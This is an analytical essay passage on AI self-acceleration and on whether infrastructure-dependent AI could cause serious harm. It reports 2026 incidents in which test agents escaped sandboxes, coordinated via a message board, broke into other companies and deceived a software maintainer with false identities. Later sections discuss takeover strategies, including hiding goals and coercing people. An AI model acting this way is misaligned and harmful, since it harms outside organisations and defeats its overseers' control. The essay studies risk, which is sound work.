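In the 100-day project, the samples take up 10 per cent of the time at first and 92 per cent once the AI has sped up the rest. Making the AI another 10 times faster would save less than a day. Halving the time for the samples would save 5 days and bring the overall speed-up to about 17. The people in charge, or an AI that planned the project, would have a strong reason to shorten the sample time next.

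AI systems could replace some laboratory work with computer simulations, or choose experiments that give an answer sooner. They could also run many experiments at once, which would reduce the number of rounds, though each experiment would take as long as before. They could also automate jobs that only people did before. Yudkowsky notes that the world economy did not run out of wheat in 1200 and stop growing, because people keep finding ways round shortages.

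Money can also remove some bottlenecks. Better AI systems earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which help produce better systems. This works only if chips, electricity and building sites are available. According to Cunningham and colleagues, developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Some delays are hard to shorten. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay on AI's role in its own development, observes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before its constitutional date. But an AI that wanted power might not need to wait for either. A drug company needs to test whether its product is safe for patients, but someone who intended harm could skip that test.

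An acceleration can also run out. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI makes only one of them more efficient, the total computing power needed can never fall by more than half. Progress would look very fast while that process improved and would stall soon after. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They add that a program which already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can at most double its speed, however clever its programmer.

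### AI in AI research

The best place to look for these effects is inside AI companies, where AI systems now do much of the work. Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026. Its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 survey of 130 staff on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the real gain was somewhat smaller.

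Anthropic soon ran into Amdahl's law. Claude wrote code faster than people could check it, so human review became a bottleneck. The company then had Claude review every proposed change. In a test on old code, Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. This could save people a lot of work, but Claude would still have missed about two thirds of those bugs, so it can't replace human reviewers entirely.

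In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL4 AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, doing large parts of a task under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas that Anthropic measured.

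The index measures who does the work, not how fast the research goes. If the 26 per cent had taken up 26 per cent of the time, and Claude now did it instantly while everything else stayed the same, the research would go only 1.35 times faster. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because its work still takes time and needs supervision. No standard method exists for such measurements, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI.

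OpenAI's figures have a similar limitation. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's spending on AI coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. This measures how much researchers use the agents, but not how much they discover with them.

Results on specific tasks are more mixed. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was.

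METR, which tests AI systems, gave six AI models a program with much less room for improvement. It came from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further gain of 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. The AI models started from a highly optimised version and could each spend up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. We should expect this if AI is excellent at finding the easy improvements and ordinary at finding the rest, although newer models may do better.

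Deciding what to try may be the hardest part of research to automate. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to suggest a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model from November 2025. But in 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time. The models are getting better at spotting mistakes, but good human judgement still seems to be ahead.

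### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI that improves AI will lead to faster and faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues turn the question into one that companies could answer by measurement. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even without more human researchers or more chips. In simplified form, it happens when:

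*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

- *r* is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of the same ability.
- *e* is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable. It includes the work that AI does.
- *c* is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithmic efficiency increases.

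If the product is below 1, each round of improvement produces a smaller one and the acceleration fades. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. They put *c* at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models. On that estimate, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score.

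The threshold for *e* is then 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Seven points would then roughly triple research effort, which is enough to triple the efficiency again.

Nobody has measured *e* directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues combine the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8 with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. This gives 9 per cent per point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold, which would have required a total gain of about ninefold.

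A change in one estimate can reverse this result. The same paper lists a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year, counting every stage of development. Substituting only that figure raises *r* to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent that the rough check gave. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year because companies are using so many AI agents, and that would raise the threshold. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

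Their model also allows for acceleration in only a few fields. AI systems could become extremely good at improving algorithms, which are fairly easy to test, without becoming much better at work where results are slow or unclear. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than rapid progress in everything. It would give people some protection in medicine, manufacturing and politics, where AI would still have to wait for real-world results, but much less in computer security, where a program can try thousands of attacks on a copy of another program and learn at once which ones work.

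## Can a system that could not survive alone still do serious harm?

An AI with a large advantage in computer security alone would still need people for its power, chips and repairs. That dependence does not rule out serious harm, because the ability to keep running without human upkeep is different from the ability to do damage while running. A match that burns for a few seconds, for example, can start a fire that destroys a town. People who raise the niche objection tend to treat the two abilities as one.

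### Viruses and computer worms

A virus can copy itself only inside a living cell, so it depends on its host at least as much as an AI depends on a data centre. Yet the World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic led, directly or indirectly, to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

A virus depends on its hosts, but it can still kill most of a host population before milder strains take over. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had largely replaced the original, because a rabbit that dies quickly has less time to infect others. By then the rabbit population had fallen from an estimated 600 million to about 100 million. An AI might hold back sooner if it could plan ahead, as the survival version of the objection assumes.

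A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. It exists only on computers that other people own, power and connect. Slammer, which appeared in January 2003, did not save itself to disk, so restarting a computer removed it. It still infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, and put many cash machines out of action. It also disabled a safety display for nearly five hours at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which was out of service at the time.

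A simple rule from the study of epidemics explains how something so fragile can spread so far:

R = *n* × *t*

For a computer worm, R = *n* × *t*, where *n* is the number of new machines that each infected machine infects per hour and *t* is the number of hours before the worm is removed from it. The outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Suppose each copy infects three machines an hour and lasts one hour. R is then 3, and the tenth round of infection reaches 3¹⁰, or 59,049 machines, if enough vulnerable ones remain, even though no copy has lasted longer than an hour. If defenders removed each copy within 15 minutes, R would be 0.75 and the worm would soon disappear. A worm with short-lived copies can therefore still do wide damage, unless defenders remove them fast enough to keep R below 1.

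### NotPetya

The NotPetya worm shows how much damage a program can do while wrecking the machines it runs on. In 2017 attackers took over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. On 27 June they sent out the worm disguised as an ordinary update.

NotPetya spread inside each organisation by exploiting a Windows flaw for which many customers had not installed Microsoft's fix. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, including those with the fix. Within about an hour of infecting a machine, it restarted it and scrambled the records the computer needed to find its files, which also left the worm unable to run there. The screen then showed a ransom demand, but paying didn't help because the attackers had no working way to restore the data.

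The attack hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and airports, and staff at the Chernobyl nuclear site had to measure radiation by hand. It also reached foreign companies through their Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk lost the use of its computers around the world, and lorries queued outside its port terminals, unable to deliver their containers. The drug maker Merck had to interrupt production and borrow doses of a vaccine from an American government stockpile. A hospital group in Pennsylvania postponed operations.

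The White House's rough estimate of the total damage from the NotPetya worm was more than $10 billion. Merck alone reported losses in the hundreds of millions. In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the worm, which had also infected Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

Recovery took a great deal of human work and some luck. Maersk's chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. They also needed an intact copy of the directory that controlled who could log in to the company's network. They found one in Ghana, on a machine that a power cut had taken offline before the worm arrived.

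NotPetya is good evidence that a program that depends on human-built infrastructure can do serious harm. It is weaker evidence about AI, because people wrote it and chose how to release it. The worm followed fixed instructions and couldn't invent a new method when one failed, whereas an AI agent, which uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks over many steps, sometimes can.

### How supply routes carry harm

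The connections that a computer needs to do its work also let it affect other computers. Businesses installed M.E.Doc's updates because accounting software has to be updated when tax law changes. Hospitals, banks and power companies also have good reasons to connect their systems to suppliers and customers, and many of them run the same few programs. A flaw in one widely used program can therefore affect thousands of otherwise unrelated organisations.

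A system that could not survive alone can do serious harm even without an attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time.

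AI agents also depend on outside connections. An agent usually has to download other people's software to write and run programs, and many tasks require a web search or access to a company's files. Cutting these connections would make the agent safer but much less useful. The infrastructure that proponents of the niche objection see as a constraint on an AI also gives it a way to reach people.

### Three routes to harm

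Swoboda and colleagues divide the extinction risks that writers discuss into two groups. One covers accidents and misuse by people, and the other covers AI systems that adopt goals opposed to human interests. For the niche objection a slightly different division works better, because dependence has a different effect on each of three routes:

- People misuse AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who took an AI system for designing medicines and easily repurposed it to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons. Someone would still have to make the chemicals.
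- An AI system acts beyond its instructions. It might break into a computer that its operators never asked it to enter, for example, because that seems to help with its task.
- A service that relies on AI fails. A hospital that used an AI system to sort urgent cases would have trouble if the system stopped during a busy night.

Dependence gives no protection against misuse, because the people who want to do harm also keep the system running. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the related point that people can cause severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy. Dependence increases the danger on the third route, where the harm comes from the AI being unable to keep running. In a mild case, Waymo's cars blocked roads during the San Francisco power cut.

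In November 2026, disruptions hit the American aviation regulator, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and a government minister repeated a suggestion that superintelligence was responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, investigators and the companies reported no evidence of AI involvement and pointed instead to a router installation, a network capacity problem and a software bug. The outages show how fragile shared services can be, but they are not examples of harm by AI.

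The survival and shutdown versions of the objection mostly concern the second route, where an AI acts against the wishes of the people who run it. Three sets of incidents in 2026 provide direct evidence about that route.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents on OpenAI's computers, in isolated environments called sandboxes. They were supposed to work separately and have no internet access. But OpenAI had connected them to a shared store of programs so that they could install software, and the store had its own internet connection. The agents found ways to use the store to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another.

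METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade their answers. They already had the correct answers to many tasks, but expected the scorer to reject any obtained in an unintended way.

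The scorer made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that none of this improved the agents' scores. Many were working on tasks that may have had no solution, and they kept trying increasingly extreme methods instead of giving up.

The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with the public models or datasets that its customers use. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company later reconstructed the incident and found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets. The agents also gained full control of a research cluster (a group of linked computers) inside OpenAI.

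Several things ended the attack, and OpenAI's intervention came last. Much of the activity faded after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, closed the flaws and replaced the stolen passwords without knowing whose AI it was. OpenAI began to stop the runs only after its own security alert on 19 July. The agents could not have run without OpenAI's electricity, yet they spent about two and a half days inside another company's systems, and OpenAI did not link them to the intrusion until 20 July, a week after the attack.

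Hugging Face also used AI in its defence. Its monitoring software relied on a language model to pick out suspicious signals, and other AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial AI services had blocked requests to examine the attackers' commands because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an openly available model on its own computers instead.

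METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records, and say those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from METR's report. But OpenAI and Hugging Face published their own accounts, which agree on the central facts, so this is the best documented of the three cases.

### Three more organisations

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into three organisations' systems, the earliest in April. The test machines were part of an arrangement with an outside company, and someone had left them connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

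In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took passwords and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs of this test, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful program on a public registry where programmers download software. The program ran on 15 real computers before the registry's automatic defences removed it after about an hour. One of the computers belonged to a security company that Claude had never heard of, and Claude used passwords from that machine to get further into the company's systems.

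In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped by itself after concluding that the target was real.

Mythos 5 had to deal with several human services before it could publish its program. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the address. It could not find a free number and failed in several attempts to obtain money for one, so it looked for an email provider that did not require one, and found it. The phone and payment systems stopped the model for a while, but they blocked only one way of getting an account, and it found another, which a worm like NotPetya could not have done.

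Anthropic regards the incidents mainly as an operational failure, because the models had false information about where they were. That false information matters for judging the models' intentions, but much less for judging what they could do. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, and in most cases the run ended without anyone outside knowing about it.

### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

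The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, ran a set of security exercises 122 times in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 10 runs in which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

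In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into publicly used software. Volunteers often maintain such software and review changes that strangers propose. The agent studied the people in charge, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve its change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer still refused to approve the change.

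AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended every run within about an hour of the alert, though the activity had begun three days earlier. The institute says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and human vigilance made the difference. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another testing body disclosed further cases the same day, and that some of the attempts by the two companies' models had succeeded.

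### Harm without survival

None of these agents needed to survive for long. The Hugging Face attack continued as individual runs ended, because the message board preserved what earlier agents had learned. One agent that organised much of the work was the designated successor to the agent that started the board. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the others. In AISI's tests, too, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

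A group of short-lived agents can keep up an attack for days if they can store their work somewhere. They still depend on whoever launches new agents and on the company whose storage they use. OpenAI accidentally wiped an earlier message board when it rebuilt the software store in early July, and the agents soon made another.

### What later reports add

The number of known incidents has grown since July. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Nobody can tell how much harm this figure represents without knowing how they define an incident.

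On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other events. The state says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. IBTimes UK notes that the higher figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the claims. California also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

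The lawsuit also says that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The incidents led to pauses in training at OpenAI.

The incidents vary widely in seriousness. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in one incident, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. A count that includes both this incident and the Hugging Face attack gives some indication of how often agents exceed their instructions, but very little of how much damage they cause.

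### Does the harm stay digital?

A sceptic can accept all these reports and still think the danger is modest. The agents stole some data and passwords, a few companies had to clean up their systems, and nobody was hurt. On this view, the harm is digital, local and recoverable. An AI still has to get people to produce any physical result, such as a broken machine or a dangerous chemical.

This is almost entirely right as a description of the 2026 incidents. Even Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who has warned about the technology for years, told an audience in November that the events so far were "occurring in cyberspace", although he added that they could easily happen in financial markets. The claim is much weaker when applied to what software can do in general.

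Cyberattacks have damaged and disabled physical equipment. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while showing the operators normal readings, and probably destroyed about a thousand of them. In December 2015 attackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. In 2017 other attackers tampered with a safety system meant to prevent explosions and poisonous gas leaks at a Saudi petrochemical plant. The plant shut down and nobody was hurt.

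People planned all three attacks, usually over many months, and needed detailed knowledge of the equipment. The attacks show that a program can reach physical machinery through the computers that control it, but not that an AI could do this without human help. The Ukrainian case also supports the sceptic on recovery, because crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored the power within about six hours. Restoring it would have been harder if the attackers had destroyed the equipment or the companies had given up manual controls.

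Attacks on ordinary office or laboratory computers can also lead to deaths by stopping services that doctors rely on. In June 2024 criminals disabled the systems of Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for several London hospitals, without touching any medical equipment. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. One of the hospital trusts later confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed.

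The harm can also spread beyond where it starts. NotPetya reached American hospitals from an accounting program in Ukraine, and Claude's harmful program ran on computers unrelated to its task. Only some harm is recoverable. A company can reinstall its computers, as Maersk did, but it can't make stolen information secret again, and nobody can reverse a death.

### Harm that passes through people

The sceptic's last point is that people stand between an AI and most physical effects. They often do, and the maintainer who turned down the harmful code in AISI's tests shows that they can prevent harm. But people can also do harm without knowing it. The accountants who installed M.E.Doc's update did what they were supposed to do. A laboratory that fills an order or a courier who delivers a parcel usually knows only a small part of the customer's plan.

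An AI might also trick or persuade people. AISI reports that the agent behind the harmful code also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful programs. AISI had never seen an agent try this on real people before. The most serious attempts failed, so they don't show how often such deception would work.

Training, colleagues and the law would give an engineer reasons to refuse if an AI asked them to sabotage a power station. AISI's maintainer was in a similar position and resisted pressure from several false identities. But an attacker can approach many people and may need only one to agree. If each person independently had a 1 per cent chance of being taken in, the chance that at least one of 300 would be is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Approaching more people would also make it more likely that somebody raised the alarm, as the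 maintainer's refusal and the public challenge to the agent's proposal suggest.

### How much harm does the evidence support?

Things that cannot survive alone can clearly do serious harm, meaning a major disaster after which people remain in charge. Covid-19 went far beyond that threshold. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, which is roughly 1 per cent of the amount Carlsmith uses to mark the upper part of the range but still comparable to the damage from a destructive storm. These examples are enough to refute the third premise of the niche objection as a general rule.

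The AI incidents of 2026 fall well short of serious harm. They matter because the agents, without being asked, found flaws in other organisations' systems, stole passwords, and in one case tried to deceive a real person. Human attackers have used the same steps in much more damaging operations. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, also calls it a warning shot and suggests that it might be the last.

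Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet, a network of computers that an attacker controls without their owners' knowledge. He thought the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars, IBTimes UK reports. Amodei has unusual access to the technology, but this is a forecast, and the agents in the known cases lost their hold on other companies' systems once defenders found them.

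There is no comparable evidence for takeover. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI describes loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents for days, but it could still stop them once it knew what they were doing. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each stage needs its own evidence: the first failure, its spread, the collapse of safeguards and the loss of any chance to recover. The 2026 incidents are good evidence of a first failure and of limited spread. An AI seeking takeover would also have to keep its power and hardware working through a long conflict with the people who maintain them, and if it caused human extinction, it would have to keep them working without people.

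## Would an AI that needs people gain from removing them?

The survival version of the niche objection holds that an AI could not, or would not, destroy the people it needs. Whether that is true depends on what the AI wants, how far ahead it plans, and how hard it is to kill everybody.

### The risk to the AI itself

*A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post on the AI Impacts blog, gives the fullest argument about choice. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The post responds to a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as if everyone on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". But both sides can lose a conflict, and Yudkowsky's picture shows only how people would lose. The argument that the AI would lose too runs roughly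 as follows:

1. The AI has long-term goals, and it has to keep running to achieve them.
2. To keep running, it needs electricity at once and new chips within several years.
3. People have the skills to supply both, and much of this is tacit knowledge.
4. The AI cannot be confident of replacing these skills until it has tried them out.
5. People would probably notice if it tried them out.

Conclusion: an AI that killed everyone without such trials would be gambling all its goals on untested abilities.

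Better robots would not remove the fourth step. Most people have fully working hands, but very few could run a chip factory. Even well-funded organisations have found it hard to copy the expertise of the leading chip makers. An AI might learn faster than they did, but it would still have to practise on real machines.

The fifth step is weaker. The post argues that it is much easier to see whether an AI is making semiconductors than whether it is lying about its goals. That holds if the AI has to practise in secret. If companies use AI systems to run chip factories and power grids because it saves money, the practice will happen in the open and nobody will take it as a warning.

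An AI might also get the skilled workers to keep working for it while it learned. The post accepts this, but points out that the AI would need many specialists around the world to cooperate, which is harder to arrange than the cooperation of a few hand-picked people. It would be harder still if the specialists had to know whom they were working for, but an engineer who services chip-making machines could keep going to work without learning that the customer had changed.

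Killing everyone might not be certain suicide for the AI either, because it would inherit whatever people left behind. It might run for some years without a national grid, on one data centre with solar panels and a warehouse of unused chips, provided robots could do the repairs from the first day. A reader of the post complains that it overstates the AI's difficulties by never trying to solve them from the AI's side. The reader agrees that a power-seeking AI would need the Earth to stay habitable for people for some time, and thinks the interesting question is how long. The inherited equipment makes failure less certain, but the odds are still unknown, and a careful planner would rather avoid the risk.

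### Does need lead to cooperation?

Richards and his co-authors are more hopeful in their 2023 essay for Noema. They expect a superintelligent AI to preserve people because it would see that it needs them, as people need the plants that produce oxygen. They think the likely result is mutualism, a relationship between species in which both benefit.

Richards and colleagues list three ways in which one species has caused the extinction of another: competing for the same resources, overhunting or overconsuming it, and changing its environment. They argue that none applies to AI as it stands, because people supply its energy and materials, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and people decide how much it affects the climate. That could change if machines did everything in the economy, from mining and shipping to building power stations and chip factories. A superintelligent AI might then decide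 that people were superfluous. They expect such an economy to be a long way off, because robotics advances more slowly than software.

Richards and colleagues use an extinction in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, to show that the more intelligent species does not always win. Plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which may have helped cause the loss of three quarters of all species. But this example also counts against their argument, because it shows that living things can destroy others without competing with them or intending any harm.

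The comparison with oxygen is also less reassuring than it seems, because needing something gives a reason to maintain the supply but no reason to care how each member of it lives. People need plants, but they have cleared a great deal of forest and replaced it with crops. A reader of *The AI apocalypse myth* makes a similar point about animals, many of which now live as livestock because people depend on them. More than 20 billion chickens are alive, so a biologist who looked only at numbers might say that chickens have benefited greatly from people.

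An AI that needs people may not need all of them. Suppose it needed 100 million people, about 1.2 per cent of humanity, to run mines, farms, power stations and factories. This figure is made up, and nobody knows the true one. The AI's dependence on these people would not directly protect anyone else. It would protect others indirectly to some extent, because modern industry relies on huge markets and on skills in unexpected places, so killing billions of people would probably wreck the supply chains that the AI needed. But the AI would have no such reason to spare people whose work it could do without.

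In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that no matter how well a machine reasons, it needs energy, equipment and some means of acting on the world, which reasoning alone does not provide. This is a good answer to anyone who treats intelligence as a kind of magic, and unlike the argument about mutual benefit, it does not rely on the AI being sensible. But it shows only that an AI would have to get these things from somewhere, and people are already supplying them in growing quantities.

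### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND, an American research organisation, examines whether an AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, who led the project and worked with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread, and then tried to disprove this. They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of society.

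The team examined three scenarios. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's verdict on each.

| Scenario | Main obstacle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads would still leave survivors | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered disease | Isolated communities would escape infection | Likelihood unknown, but extinction not ruled out |
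| Deliberate warming of the climate | Somebody would have to hide industrial production on a vast scale | A true extinction threat, though AI's role is unclear |

Killing everyone would be difficult, largely because there are so many people. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach.

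The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the key physical systems, such as factories or weapons, that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The last requirement strengthens the survival version, because it suggests that dependence would limit what the AI could do as well as what it would choose to do. In the disease scenario, the AI would have to keep acting after most people had died, to reach the communities that had cut themselves off. By then, according to the report, the infrastructure on which AI now depends "would almost certainly shut down". If so, even an AI indifferent to its own survival would stop running before it had finished.

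The requirement seems weaker in the climate scenario. The Sociable lists three minimum capabilities for that scenario, and operating without human maintainers is not among them. Vermeer notes that the gases involved stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so the warming would continue after the AI had failed for lack of maintenance. An AI that cared about its future would still have a reason not to start the warming.

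Vermeer judges that extinction would be "immensely challenging" to bring about but not impossible, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. According to the report, a disaster that left survivors could still lead to extinction later, because a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

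Critics object that the study covered only three methods of killing everyone, and that an AI far more intelligent than the researchers might find another. That is possible, but nobody can estimate how hard an undescribed method would be. The study is good evidence that the known methods are very hard to carry out, but it has little bearing on unknown ones.

### Ruling people instead of killing them

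The critics' more important objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone, because they don't need to. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million people. By analogy, an AI would only have to show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. Once it was firmly in control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including driving humans extinct.

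The figure is somewhat misleading because it leaves out the soldiers and civilians who died elsewhere in the five days of fighting. Including them would bring the share to about 0.05 per cent. More importantly, the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and was threatening to bomb another city. An AI would need some comparable means of frightening people. Even so, the example illustrates the critics' main point well. A takeover can require thousands of times fewer deaths than extinction, so the difficulty of causing extinction doesn't show that a takeover would be hard.

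The occupation that followed also shows how dependence affects a ruler. The Germans relied on Dutch officials, police and railway staff. In September 1944, about 30,000 railway workers went on strike at the request of the Dutch government in exile. The Germans brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed most, and for several weeks they blocked food shipments to the west of the country. The famine that winter killed about 20,000 people. The strike made the country harder to occupy, but the occupation lasted until Allied armies ended it.

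In ancient Sparta, for example, citizens trained for war while the helots, a subject population that greatly outnumbered them, grew their food. According to ancient writers, Sparta formally declared war on the helots every year so that killing one would not count as murder. The Spartans would have gone hungry if they had wiped out the helots, and they ruled them for centuries. Sparta's dependence was also a weakness. When a Theban army freed the helots of Messenia in about 369 BC, Sparta lost much of its farmland and labour and never regained its former power.

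Skilled workers might have more bargaining power than farm labourers, because it is hard to tell whether an engineer is doing her best. If a chip factory needs thousands of careful and willing specialists, an AI might have to treat them well. But coercion has sometimes worked even on very difficult tasks. The Soviet engineer Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber while he was a prisoner.

An AI without robots would have to recruit people to enforce its orders, as human rulers have recruited soldiers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that an AI that still needed human labour could gain power by covertly influencing political leaders and public opinion, paying people or companies to carry out tasks, or breaking into critical infrastructure. An AI weaker than its opponents would have a reason to hide its goals and pretend to share theirs.

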